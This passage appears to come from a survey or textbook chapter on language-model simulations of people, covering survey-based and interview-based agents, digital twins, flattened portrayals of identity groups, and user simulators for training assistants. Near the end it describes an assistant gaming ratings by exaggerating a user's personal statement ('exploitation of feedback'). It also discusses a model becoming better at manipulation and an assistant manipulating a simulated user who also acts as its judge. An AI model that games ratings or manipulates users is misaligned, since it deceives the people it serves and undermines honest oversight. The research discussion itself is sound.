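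Two questionnaires measure these values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate items such as "social order" as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7. In the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and choose one of six answers to "how much like you is this person?" This format suits people who find abstract words difficult. The original questionnaire has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses a version with 21.

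Some people rate every value highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. Someone who rates security 6 and benevolence 5, with an average of 5, gets scores of 1 and 0. Someone who rates them 4 and 3, with an average of 3, gets the same scores, because both people give the two values the same importance relative to their other values.

In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) build profiles from a different questionnaire, the World Values Survey, which covers 13 areas including religion, migration and corruption. For each area, they prompt a language model to act as a sociologist and summarise a respondent's answers as a coherent set of beliefs. They add a summary of the respondent's demographics and use all 14 summaries as the prompt for the simulated person. They built profiles for 480 people, 40 from each of 12 countries.

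The simulated people then filled in the same survey and leaned the same way as their real counterparts on 90.8% of questions. The profiles summarise the real people's answers, so the simulated people already had information about what they were asked. When the researchers removed one area from the profile and asked about it, accuracy fell to 57.4%. A rival method, which turns each survey answer into a sentence, reached 52.1%. Leaving out demographics hardly changed accuracy when the profile covered the area, but lowered it to 54.8% when the area was missing.

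The simulated people also did best on questions where real people mostly agree. They got 67% right on ethical norms but only 46% on economic values, which divide people more. Predicting that a respondent disapproves of stealing requires little knowledge of her, so a profile would be useful mainly for predicting her answers to questions on which she differs from her neighbours.

### Agents built from interviews

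Park, Zou and colleagues, several of whom had helped design Smallville, collected much more about each person for *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life stories and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions as it went. To build each agent, the researchers put the person's whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

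The participants and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The participants answered the questions again two weeks later and gave the same answer 81% of the time. The agents matched the participants' first answers 69% of the time. Dividing each agent's accuracy by its participant's consistency gives the normalised accuracy, which averaged 0.85.

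By comparison, agents that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, and random guessing would score about 0.33. The score can also exceed 1. Suppose a man has a 70% chance of answering yes each time he is asked any yes-or-no question. He gives the same answer twice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while an agent that always says yes matches him 70% of the time, so it scores 1.21 (0.70 / 0.58).

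The researchers have since revised the paper and rerun the agents with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026. They removed 27 survey questions that resembled the interview questions. They also tried adding each participant's other survey answers to the transcript, and fine-tuning a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on participants' responses.

| What the agent had to go on | Same survey answer as the participant |
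| --- | --- |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Interview and survey answers, with fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| (The participant, two weeks later) | 79.5% |

The interview could be much shorter, too. With a random 80% of the transcript missing, accuracy fell only to 67.1%.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much less encouraging results. They built agents, which they call digital twins, of 1,784 people. Each twin had its person's answers to more than 500 questions. The researchers then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They scored accuracy by how close an agent's answer was to the person's, so answering 6 when the person chose 5 on a seven-point scale counts as 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for agents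 given only demographics, 0.734 for agents given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

The extra information did help the twins to rank people. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers to each question averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for agents given only demographics. Correlation can improve when accuracy doesn't, because it measures how well the agents' answers track the differences between people. Suppose two similar people rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Agents with only demographics might answer 3 for both, and twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of answers are off by 1 point on average, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

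Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations, but calculated them across the questions for each person rather than across people for each question. An agent can do well on that measure by knowing which questions most people rate highly. This may be why, in the revised study, agents given only demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 on personality traits although they were no closer to the participants than the sample average was.

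The two studies also differ on whether an agent's answers are closer to its own person's than to a generic model's. Peng and colleagues' twins gave answers closer to those of a model with no personal information. Park and colleagues found the same for agents given only demographics, but their best prompted agents agreed with the participant 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%. A stronger model probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement.

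How closely the background material relates to the question probably matters more. In their interviews, participants directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring their answers to another four in ten. A person's life story is less useful for predicting whether she would share a particular news article. If relatedness does matter more, interview agents should be most useful for predicting general attitudes and least useful for predicting reactions to a product or policy that nobody has discussed with the participants. Three of the paper's authors later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, though they had already collected the data.

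### Preferences over intermediate steps

Fine-tuning can also use people's judgements of how an agent reaches a decision. Gao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations*, collected such judgements in a simulated town based on Smallville. Its agents score the importance of memories, ask themselves questions, reflect, plan, act and talk. Whenever an agent under human control reached one of these steps, GPT-4o proposed three outputs, and an annotator chose one or wrote a better one. The accepted output formed a pair with each rejected one. The annotators, eight software engineers, produced 57,239 pairs in four weeks from 30 social events with four to eight agents each.

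GPT-4o also ranked its own proposals. Its top-ranked proposal matched the annotator's choice for about half of the reflections but only 29% of the importance scores, below the 33% expected by chance. This disagreement is easy to overlook because people watching the town don't see the importance scores, but the scores help determine which memories an agent retrieves.

The researchers trained three open models on the accepted outputs and then used DPO on the pairs. Two language models rated the agents' behaviour at ten new events on five scales from 1 to 5, such as whether an agent was in the right place at the right time. The table shows the average across the five scales.

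| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With DPO as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.82 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.04 | 2.49 | 2.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.19 | 2.71 | 2.80 |

Agents under human control averaged 3.19 on the same scales, and GPT-4o averaged 2.70. Most of the gain came from imitating accepted outputs. Replacing only the component that scores memories had little effect, so the models had to make better decisions at several steps.

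In one event, Isabella was to host a coffee tasting. Before training, she invited nobody, another agent spread the wrong details, and no one came. After training, she told people about it, they passed the news on, and most of them turned up.

These improvements are in competence, not values. The annotators judged whether an output was feasible, suited the time and place, and advanced the agent's goal. Each step had only one annotator, so the data can't show how often people would disagree. Training on such choices could even make an agent a worse stand-in for a particular person. A real Isabella might well forget the invitations, but an annotator who always picks the most sensible output will train the agent to remember them.

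### Groups seen from outside

A model that plays a member of a group may draw on what people outside the group write about it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) explain why in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. People seldom state their race or disability when they write about something else, so text containing the words "a blind person" is often by someone who can see.

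The researchers tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities. Members of a group answered open questions as themselves, while other people and four language models answered as if they were members. The researchers compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers. They made 24 comparisons per identity for the question of what it is like to have that identity in America, using six measures of similarity for each model. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 of the comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

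The models also made members of a group too similar. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Their non-binary characters kept describing how hard it was to have their pronouns ignored. Real participants disagreed about what "non-binary" covers, and one used both "he" and "they".

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the flatness to a training objective that rewards the most likely text. This explanation seems incomplete. If 60% of a group would give one answer and 40% another, the standard training penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model assigns those same probabilities. It rises to 0.98 if the model gives the popular answer a probability of 90%. Later training, which favours a consistent and agreeable style, may narrow the range of answers further, and the researchers suspect this for the GPT models. But it can't be the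 only cause either, because a model trained on data that left out moralising answers also gave less varied answers than people did.

Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not all the way. Names made less difference for white identities, and they reveal little about disability. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased variety. But when it was high enough for GPT-4 to use as many unusual phrases as people did, the model wrote nonsense, and its opinions were still less varied than theirs. Designers who only want a wide range of reactions to a product can avoid identity labels, because personas built from hobbies and habits produced at least as much variety.

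All four models date from 2023. The revised study by Park and colleagues is more recent, and its results are mixed. When their agents had only demographic information, accuracy differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted levels of education. Using interviews and survey answers together reduced this gap to 2.7 points, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Interviews alone widened the gap by race.

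Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also object to leaving people out of decisions, which a designer could still do with an accurate simulation. Sighted researchers, for example, have a history of putting on blindfolds instead of asking blind people. This objection is strongest when agents replace participants, and much weaker when a designer uses agents to try out a questionnaire before giving it to people.

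### Too little variety

The lack of variety isn't limited to demographic groups. Peng and colleagues' twins varied less than people did on 154 of 164 measures. Park and colleagues measured several forms of the problem and checked how far richer information reduced them:

| Measure | People | Agents with demographics | Agents with interviews and survey answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
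| Average correlation between two questions | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 1 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The middle rows show that each agent's opinions are too ideologically consistent. A real conservative may support strict gun laws or distrust big business, but a simulated one is more likely to be conservative on every issue. A reward model fitted to such agents would have few examples of people with unusual combinations of preferences, so it would learn little about what those people want.

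The last row matters to anyone who uses agents to plan a study. The number of participants a simple experiment needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who trusts an effect 4.9 times too large will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

Fine-tuning on participants' own answers reduced the distortions more than prompting with the same information did. On the median measure, fine-tuning closed 69% of the gap between demographic agents and people, compared with 53.5% for prompting. Fine-tuning on demographics alone closed only 28%, so the improvement depended on detailed information about each person.

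### What people say and what they do

Surveys and interviews record what people say about themselves. To test behaviour, Park and colleagues had participants play five games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, a player divides a sum with a stranger who has no say.

Here the extra information did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' choices were off by 0.27 on average with demographics, 0.28 with interviews, and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so their inconsistency does not fully explain the agents' errors. Agents with more information also tracked the pattern of each person's choices less closely than demographic agents did.

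Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. Someone may sincerely describe herself as generous and still keep most of the money when nobody is watching. The agents also leaned towards the choices that earn most. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24 by making the model better at matching the average, but the model didn't learn much about individuals. It predicted the same choice for nearly everyone, and its predictions were now too generous.

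The agents also exaggerate people's tendency to present themselves well. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than the people they simulated to pay taxes for other people's health care, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. The twins matched people less closely on questions where one answer sounds more respectable.

One possible remedy is to build agents from records of behaviour. Park and colleagues cite work in which a model predicted what people would do from a log of their everyday computer use, collected with their consent. Such a log would supply some of what an interview leaves out, though most people would agree to it less readily than to a two-hour interview. Even a complete log does not establish which of the recorded actions the person endorses, as with the smoker who wants to quit.

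### Answers that depend on the wording

Different descriptions of the same person can give an agent different apparent values. In the experiment with names, "Darnell Pierre" and "a Black man" produced different opinions, though both can describe the same individual. Wang, Ren and colleagues compared four ways of turning the same survey answers into a prompt, and accuracy on the missing topics ranged from 52.1% to 57.4%. Replacing the interview transcripts with bullet points had a smaller effect, lowering survey accuracy from 69.4% to 68.7%.

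People's answers also depend on wording and context, so a faithful agent's answers should change when the person's would. People choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is also offered, and they shift towards the middle option when a more extreme one is added. Peng and colleagues found neither effect in their twins. People also tend to keep the default option. The twins did so in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the twins' training text described the famous result.

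A designer can check for both problems by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the changes in the agents' answers with the changes in people's. Agents that never changed their answers would pass an ordinary consistency test but fail this one, because people's answers do change with the wording.

### Playing people who behave badly

Developers train most language models to be harmless and considerate, but a realistic society includes people who are cruel, prejudiced or reckless. An assistant that trains among simulated customers who never lie and neighbours who never hold a grudge will be unprepared for real people.

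Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well language models play such people. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a description of the character and a scene to continue. A language model then listed everything that was out of character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score for a performance is

score = 5 − 0.5 × sum of the ratings − 0.1 × highest rating + 0.15 × number of turns spoken

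A character who speaks four times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 1, gets 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3. The average over all models was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

Most of the decline occurred between flawed characters and egoists. This is a problem for simulated societies because they need ordinary selfish agents, even if they need few villains. The models had the most trouble with manipulative and deceitful characters, and often made schemers openly aggressive instead. An assistant that had encountered only these schemers would learn to look for anger instead of charm as a sign of manipulation.

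Yi and colleagues blame safety training, and report that models with strong safety training did particularly badly. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and scheming characters may be harder to write than virtuous ones. The judge was also a language model, which may miss the same things as the models playing the characters. Two results from other work offer the explanation some support. Pang and colleagues' model could no longer run useful simulations after training only on revised answers to harmful requests. Wang, Ren and colleagues had eight of their simulated people and a model with no profile hold debates about accepting newcomers. The model with no profile was the most welcoming throughout.

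Simple changes to the prompt haven't solved the problem. Villains scored 2.61 when Yi and colleagues told the model that it was the character and 2.60 when they told it to play the character. Letting models reason before they answered didn't generally solve the problem either.

Detailed profiles have worked better, at least for unpopular opinions. In the debates, the profiles of an American and a Russian native kept both agents below 50 out of 100 on accepting newcomers for all 40 rounds, even though other participants were more welcoming. Wang, Ren and colleagues still expect difficulty with more strongly safety-trained models and with groups whose views are extreme. Opinions are also easier to portray than conduct, because a model can copy an opinion, such as distrust of immigrants, from its profile, but has to choose a con artist's lies itself.

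Yi and colleagues offer more than 50,000 other character portrayals as training data for this purpose. A model that learned to play manipulators convincingly would presumably also be better at manipulating people, which safety training is meant to prevent. Developers could limit the risk by using one model to play the simulated people and training another as the assistant, as Liu and colleagues did for a different reason. The model that plays the simulated people would then not need to talk to the public.

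## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with real ones

Liu and colleagues and Pang and colleagues trained their models with criticism of single answers, so the models never had to keep a conversation going. Real users leave things out, change their minds and lose patience. To prepare an assistant for this, developers let it practise with a user simulator, a simulated person whose only task is to converse with the assistant. Two studies from 2026 recruited hundreds of real people to test how well such simulators work.

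### The training loop

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, use a typical version of the loop:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as turning a website into a PDF. This summary is the hidden goal.
2. The simulator receives the goal and writes the user's messages. The assistant sees only the conversation.
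3. The two take turns until the simulator ends the conversation or the user has sent five messages.
4. Two judges, both language models, read the goal and the whole conversation and rate the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The average of their ratings is the reward.
5. The program runs five conversations for the same goal. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes the assistant's replies in the better conversations more likely and those in the worse ones less likely.

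GRPO compares each reward with the others in its group. If the five conversations earn 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the program subtracts the mean, 7, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.4. The best conversation then counts for +1.4, the worst for −1.4, and the middle one has no effect. One training run takes about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors.

The assistant doesn't see the simulated user's goal during training because it won't see a real user's goal. It has to infer the goal from the messages or ask.

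### The user as environment

In a gridworld, fixed rules determine what happens after each move. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far, the action is a reply, and the next state depends on what the user writes back. The user therefore takes the place of the grid's rules, and an assistant that trains with one user simulator learns to give replies that work well with that simulator.

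Suppose an assistant responds to every request with six questions. If the simulated user answers all six, the judges will see a well-informed final draft and reward the strategy. A real user might answer only the first question, or leave.

The usual simulator is a language model told to play a user, and its messages tend to be cooperative, well organised and easy to predict. Real users' messages are often none of these. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, one person asked for a website "as an PDF" and received a list of steps. The person asked whether ChatGPT could do it instead, and left when it apologised and said it couldn't. An assistant trained only with well-organised, persistent users has little experience of such conversations.

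### What real users preferred

Suh and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing only the simulator. They trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with the same judges and algorithm but four different simulators, all built from one 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-players. The first invented the whole conversation, the second started from a real user's opening message, and the third also received a random description of how to behave, such as being impatient or making typing errors. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model to predict what real users wrote in about 270,000 WildChat conversations.

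They then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side. Participants chose the better reply at each turn, for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. A tie counts as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with the simplest role-player, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
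| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator, against simplest role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training an assistant on about 100,000 conversations with a role-player produced no improvement that people could detect, though there may have been a small one. Participants often found this assistant thorough but stiff and prone to using bullet points. They described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and better at following the conversation, but said its replies were sometimes too long.

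The human study included only the simplest role-player. Suh and colleagues compared the others on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real users. Each request has a checklist of about eleven requirements, and a separate group of language models judged whether a reply met them. The last two columns below give the judges' scores, out of 100, when the assistants talked to the simplest role-player and to a new simulator, which the researchers had fine-tuned on later conversations and kept out of the assistants' training.

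| Training partner | Checklist items met | Wins against untrained | Score with simplest role-player | Score with new simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.1% | – | 68.5 | 61.1 |
| Simplest role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| With real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| With personas as well | 57.7% | 61.3% | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

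The improved role-players close about half of the gap between the simplest one and the fine-tuned simulator. Most of that improvement comes from the real opening messages. Personas added only 1.1 points on the checklists, and in a direct comparison the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, which could easily be chance.

The score columns show that testing an assistant with its own training partner can be misleading. Training with the simplest role-player raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that role-player but by only 12 with the new simulator, and the participants noticed no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained at least 20 points with both. Testing with an unfamiliar simulator can therefore provide a useful warning, but the 12-point gain would still have suggested a sizeable improvement where people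 saw none.

A bigger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Replacing the role-player's model with a newer one of 32 billion parameters raised the checklist score from 57.7% to 59.2%, a change within the margin of error. Fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

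The advantage over the simplest role-player was largest in creative writing (12.9 points), role-play (11.8) and editing (10.2). There was no significant difference in mathematics and coding, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on handling the user. The human study used only writing tasks, so its 58.1% probably comes from the area where this kind of training helps most.

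Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, by having it write the next reply in real, recorded conversations. It met 61.0% of the checklist requirements on WildBench, beating every assistant trained with a role-player and tying with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher in full conversations with simulators. But a developer who has real conversations and only a role-playing simulator might do better to train without it.

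### How far simulators are from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the simulators themselves with people. It used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop, looking up orders and changing bookings while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

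They summarise the results in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, clarification, and reaction to errors. Each combines several measures, and a measure on which the simulator has value M and people have value H scores

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's were polite by the researchers' word lists, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48.

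The fifth score compares the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and find the difference between the two rates at each level. If the difference is 10 points on half of the tasks and 20 on the other half, the average is 15 and the score is 85. The sixth compares the ratings that simulators and people give the agent afterwards.

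The table shows the best simulator, a well-known model, and one fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages. The first column compares groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic maximum.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
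| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 62.0 |

The simulators were too uniform. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote. The simulators were also too cooperative. A simulated customer would often open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person would say she needed help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people complained that it was ridiculous, while simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. This made the agent's job easier, and it completed up to 77.8% of tasks with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people.

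The simulators rated their experience with the agent more generously than people did. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, which overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the length of the scale and the overall experience by 18%. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's automatic check, which tests whether the database ends up in the expected state, matched people's opinions no better. People considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and not fully successful in a third of those that passed. Later audits found errors in the benchmark, which may explain some of this disagreement.

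The index has its own weaknesses. It compares averages over all customers, which simulated customers can match without varying as people do. It also gives its six parts equal weight, although they may not matter equally for training. Suh and colleagues compared their simulators' messages with real ones and found that similarity in meaning, length and when the user stops roughly tracked how good the trained assistant was, while similarity in capitalisation and average word length did not. Finally, Zhou and colleagues' participants were acting too, and a participant pretending to have missed a flight was probably calmer than a real customer would be.

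### Why a better model is not enough

These problems do not reliably shrink as language models improve. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with the models' rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A higher ranking reliably went with more faithful simulation only among OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, ahead of the much stronger GPT-5 at 72.4. Training a model to be a patient, helpful assistant also makes it behave less like a real customer.

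Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash play the customers in τ-bench for an agent that ran on GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded 82.4 to 84.4% of the time with these simulated customers and 63.6% of the time with people. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people when the agent ran on the older GPT-5.2. If the human figure in *MIMESIS* comes from their data, part of the difference may reflect a better agent instead of easier customers.

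Better instructions haven't solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt describing the differences they had found and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated users of a search system, who wrote 37.5 words per message where real users wrote 12.8. Prompting wasn't enough to close the gap, which required changing the model's weights.

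UserLM-8B's low score seems to contradict Suh and colleagues, whose best simulator came from the same kind of fine-tuning. UserLM-8B probably scored low because τ-bench gives the customer detailed instructions, which a small model trained on casual chats follows badly. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator to struggle on τ-bench too. A simulator trained on people's chats with ChatGPT may therefore need different data to play an airline's customers.

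### Teaching a simulator to be difficult

Several groups now train simulators for realism. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewards a simulator when a judge finds its message hard to tell from the real user's. This worked better than rewarding similarity to the real message, at least when another language model judged the results. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found that each of 24 simulators missed some of the ways people behave in coding and writing tasks, and combined pairs in which each simulator produced behaviors the other missed.

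Phan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model to simulate users. They trained it on human conversations, including some in which users had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. They used these reports to compile a list of 13 realistic user habits, such as judging an answer by unstated criteria, gradually raising demands, and refusing to answer clarifying questions. They then rewarded the simulator for showing these habits naturally and at suitable moments.

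One agent trained with this realistic simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user. Both were then tested with nine simulators that neither had encountered in training. The agent trained with the realistic simulator scored higher with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1. Its average rose to 31.1 when training also used a coaching model, which read the simulator's private thoughts after each reply and noted what the agent could have done better. Training then favoured the words the agent would have been more likely to use if it had been given the note.

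No people took part in the test of the agents. The agents did well with nine unfamiliar simulators, which is a good sign given what Suh and colleagues found. But five of the nine were general-purpose models of the kind that Phan and colleagues themselves consider unrealistic.

### Simulators that rate the assistant themselves

Users who are unhappy with an answer often rephrase the question without saying the answer was poor. A judge that sees only the conversation may miss their dissatisfaction. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to write a private evaluation before each message. The evaluation contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a few words of feedback. It also records whether the assistant followed the instruction and whether the user will criticise it, praise it or do neither. The rating can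 serve as the reward, without a separate judge.

WildChat doesn't record what its users were thinking, so Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed how they evaluated the assistant in about 239,000 messages, using the user's next message as evidence. By its count, users criticised the assistant in 14% of messages and praised it in 1%. These guesses could be systematically wrong, but Naous and colleagues also checked the trained simulators against ratings people gave in 909 other conversations. For the smallest simulator, with 4 billion parameters, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the same model with only a prompt. For the largest, with 27 billion, it was 0.38 compared with 0.34, a difference that could be due to chance.

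They then used the smallest simulators to train an assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, and tested it on WildBench.

| Simulator | Source of reward | Checklist items met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 28.8% |
| Role-player | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Role-player | Its own ratings | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuned, without evaluations | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
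| Fine-tuned, with evaluations | Its own ratings | 41.4% |

The main benefit of training without a judge is that it took less than half the computation. The differences in quality are small, and repeated runs of the same model varied by up to a point. Naous and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Suh and colleagues, and the direction is the same, but the effect is much weaker. With a separate judge and real opening messages, Naous and colleagues gained 0.8 points from fine-tuning the simulator, while Suh and colleagues gained 5.1 for the same assistant. Naous and colleagues used simulators less than a third of the size, which may explain some of the difference.

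Naous and colleagues didn't test the trained assistant with people either. Using one model as both user and judge also removes a safeguard, because a separate judge might detect if the assistant had learned to manipulate the simulated user.

### Personas with hidden preferences

In these studies the hidden goal is a task, but it can also be a preference about how the assistant should behave. In *PB-GRPO*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 128 personas, four for each of 32 hidden preferences. One persona, Yining Luo, is a design student whose father keeps comparing her with a successful cousin. She wants someone to listen and acknowledge that she has been trying hard, but says only that she feels worn out. If the assistant offers advice, her answers get shorter. Claude Sonnet 4 plays her for up to eight rounds and also scores how well the conversation satisfied her, from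 0 to 1.

The researchers changed how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose four conversations with Yining score 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52, and four with another persona who wants the same thing score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Ordinary GRPO divides by each persona's own standard deviation, so Yining's best conversation counts for +1.4 and the other persona's for +1.3, although Yining's was only 0.01 above her average and the other was 0.3 above its average. The new method still subtracts each persona's own average, but divides by a standard deviation pooled over all personas with the same preference, here 0.16. The two conversations then count for +0.06 and +1.9, so the assistant learns little from small differences like those between Yining's conversations, which are probably noise.

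With 100 new personas, the assistant scored above 0.7 in 63.75% of conversations, compared with 54.6% for ordinary GRPO and 38.5% for a method that pools over all users. This is good evidence about the algorithm, but it only weakly suggests that the assistant would understand a real student, because Claude Sonnet 4 filled out the personas, played them and judged the results, and nobody compared its scores with people's. A real Yining might also want sympathy at first and advice ten minutes later, while the simulated one's preferences never change.

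*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tutoring. Each simulated student has a hidden preference for either direct explanation or guiding questions, and the student's next reply serves as feedback on what the tutor just did. A separate program then chooses a teaching style based on the dialogue. Language models, again serving as judges, rated the tutor better than the alternatives at matching the students' preferences.

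### Satisfaction and considered values

The rewards and tests in this work measure whether the user got what she asked for and liked it. Suh and colleagues' judges looked at whether a reply matched the user's intent and was useful and clear. Participants in that study typically took about two minutes to choose between two replies. Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the task had succeeded, how efficient and humanlike the agent seemed, and whether they would use it again.

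People can like a reply that conflicts with their own values. Suppose an applicant asks for an impressive personal statement, and the assistant turns two afternoons of volunteering into years of service. The applicant prefers this draft to an accurate one, and a judge who knows she wanted to impress gives it a 9. She also values honesty and may regret the draft when an interviewer asks about it, but nothing in the training loop would lower the reward for that. The assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator improved most on checklist items about neutrality and cultural sensitivity, but those items concern a reply's tone and balance rather than whether the user would still endorse it later.

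The same question arises in the tutoring study. A student who prefers direct explanations might learn more from guiding questions, and might later wish the tutor had insisted on them, but a tutor that follows her preference will never find out.

A developer could reply that an assistant should not second-guess its users, and that seems right when the task is writing a blog post. But even a developer who wanted to train for considered values would lack the data, because WildChat's records end with the conversation. Researchers could start collecting it by asking participants a month later whether they had used what the assistant wrote and were still glad they had.

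## When the learner exploits the people who rate it

The applicant who wanted an impressive personal statement gave a high rating to a draft that exaggerated her volunteering. If training keeps rewarding such drafts, the assistant will learn to exaggerate. Behaviour that raises the rating without serving the person who gives it is called exploitation of feedback. Training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, so the learner can exploit feedback without intending to.

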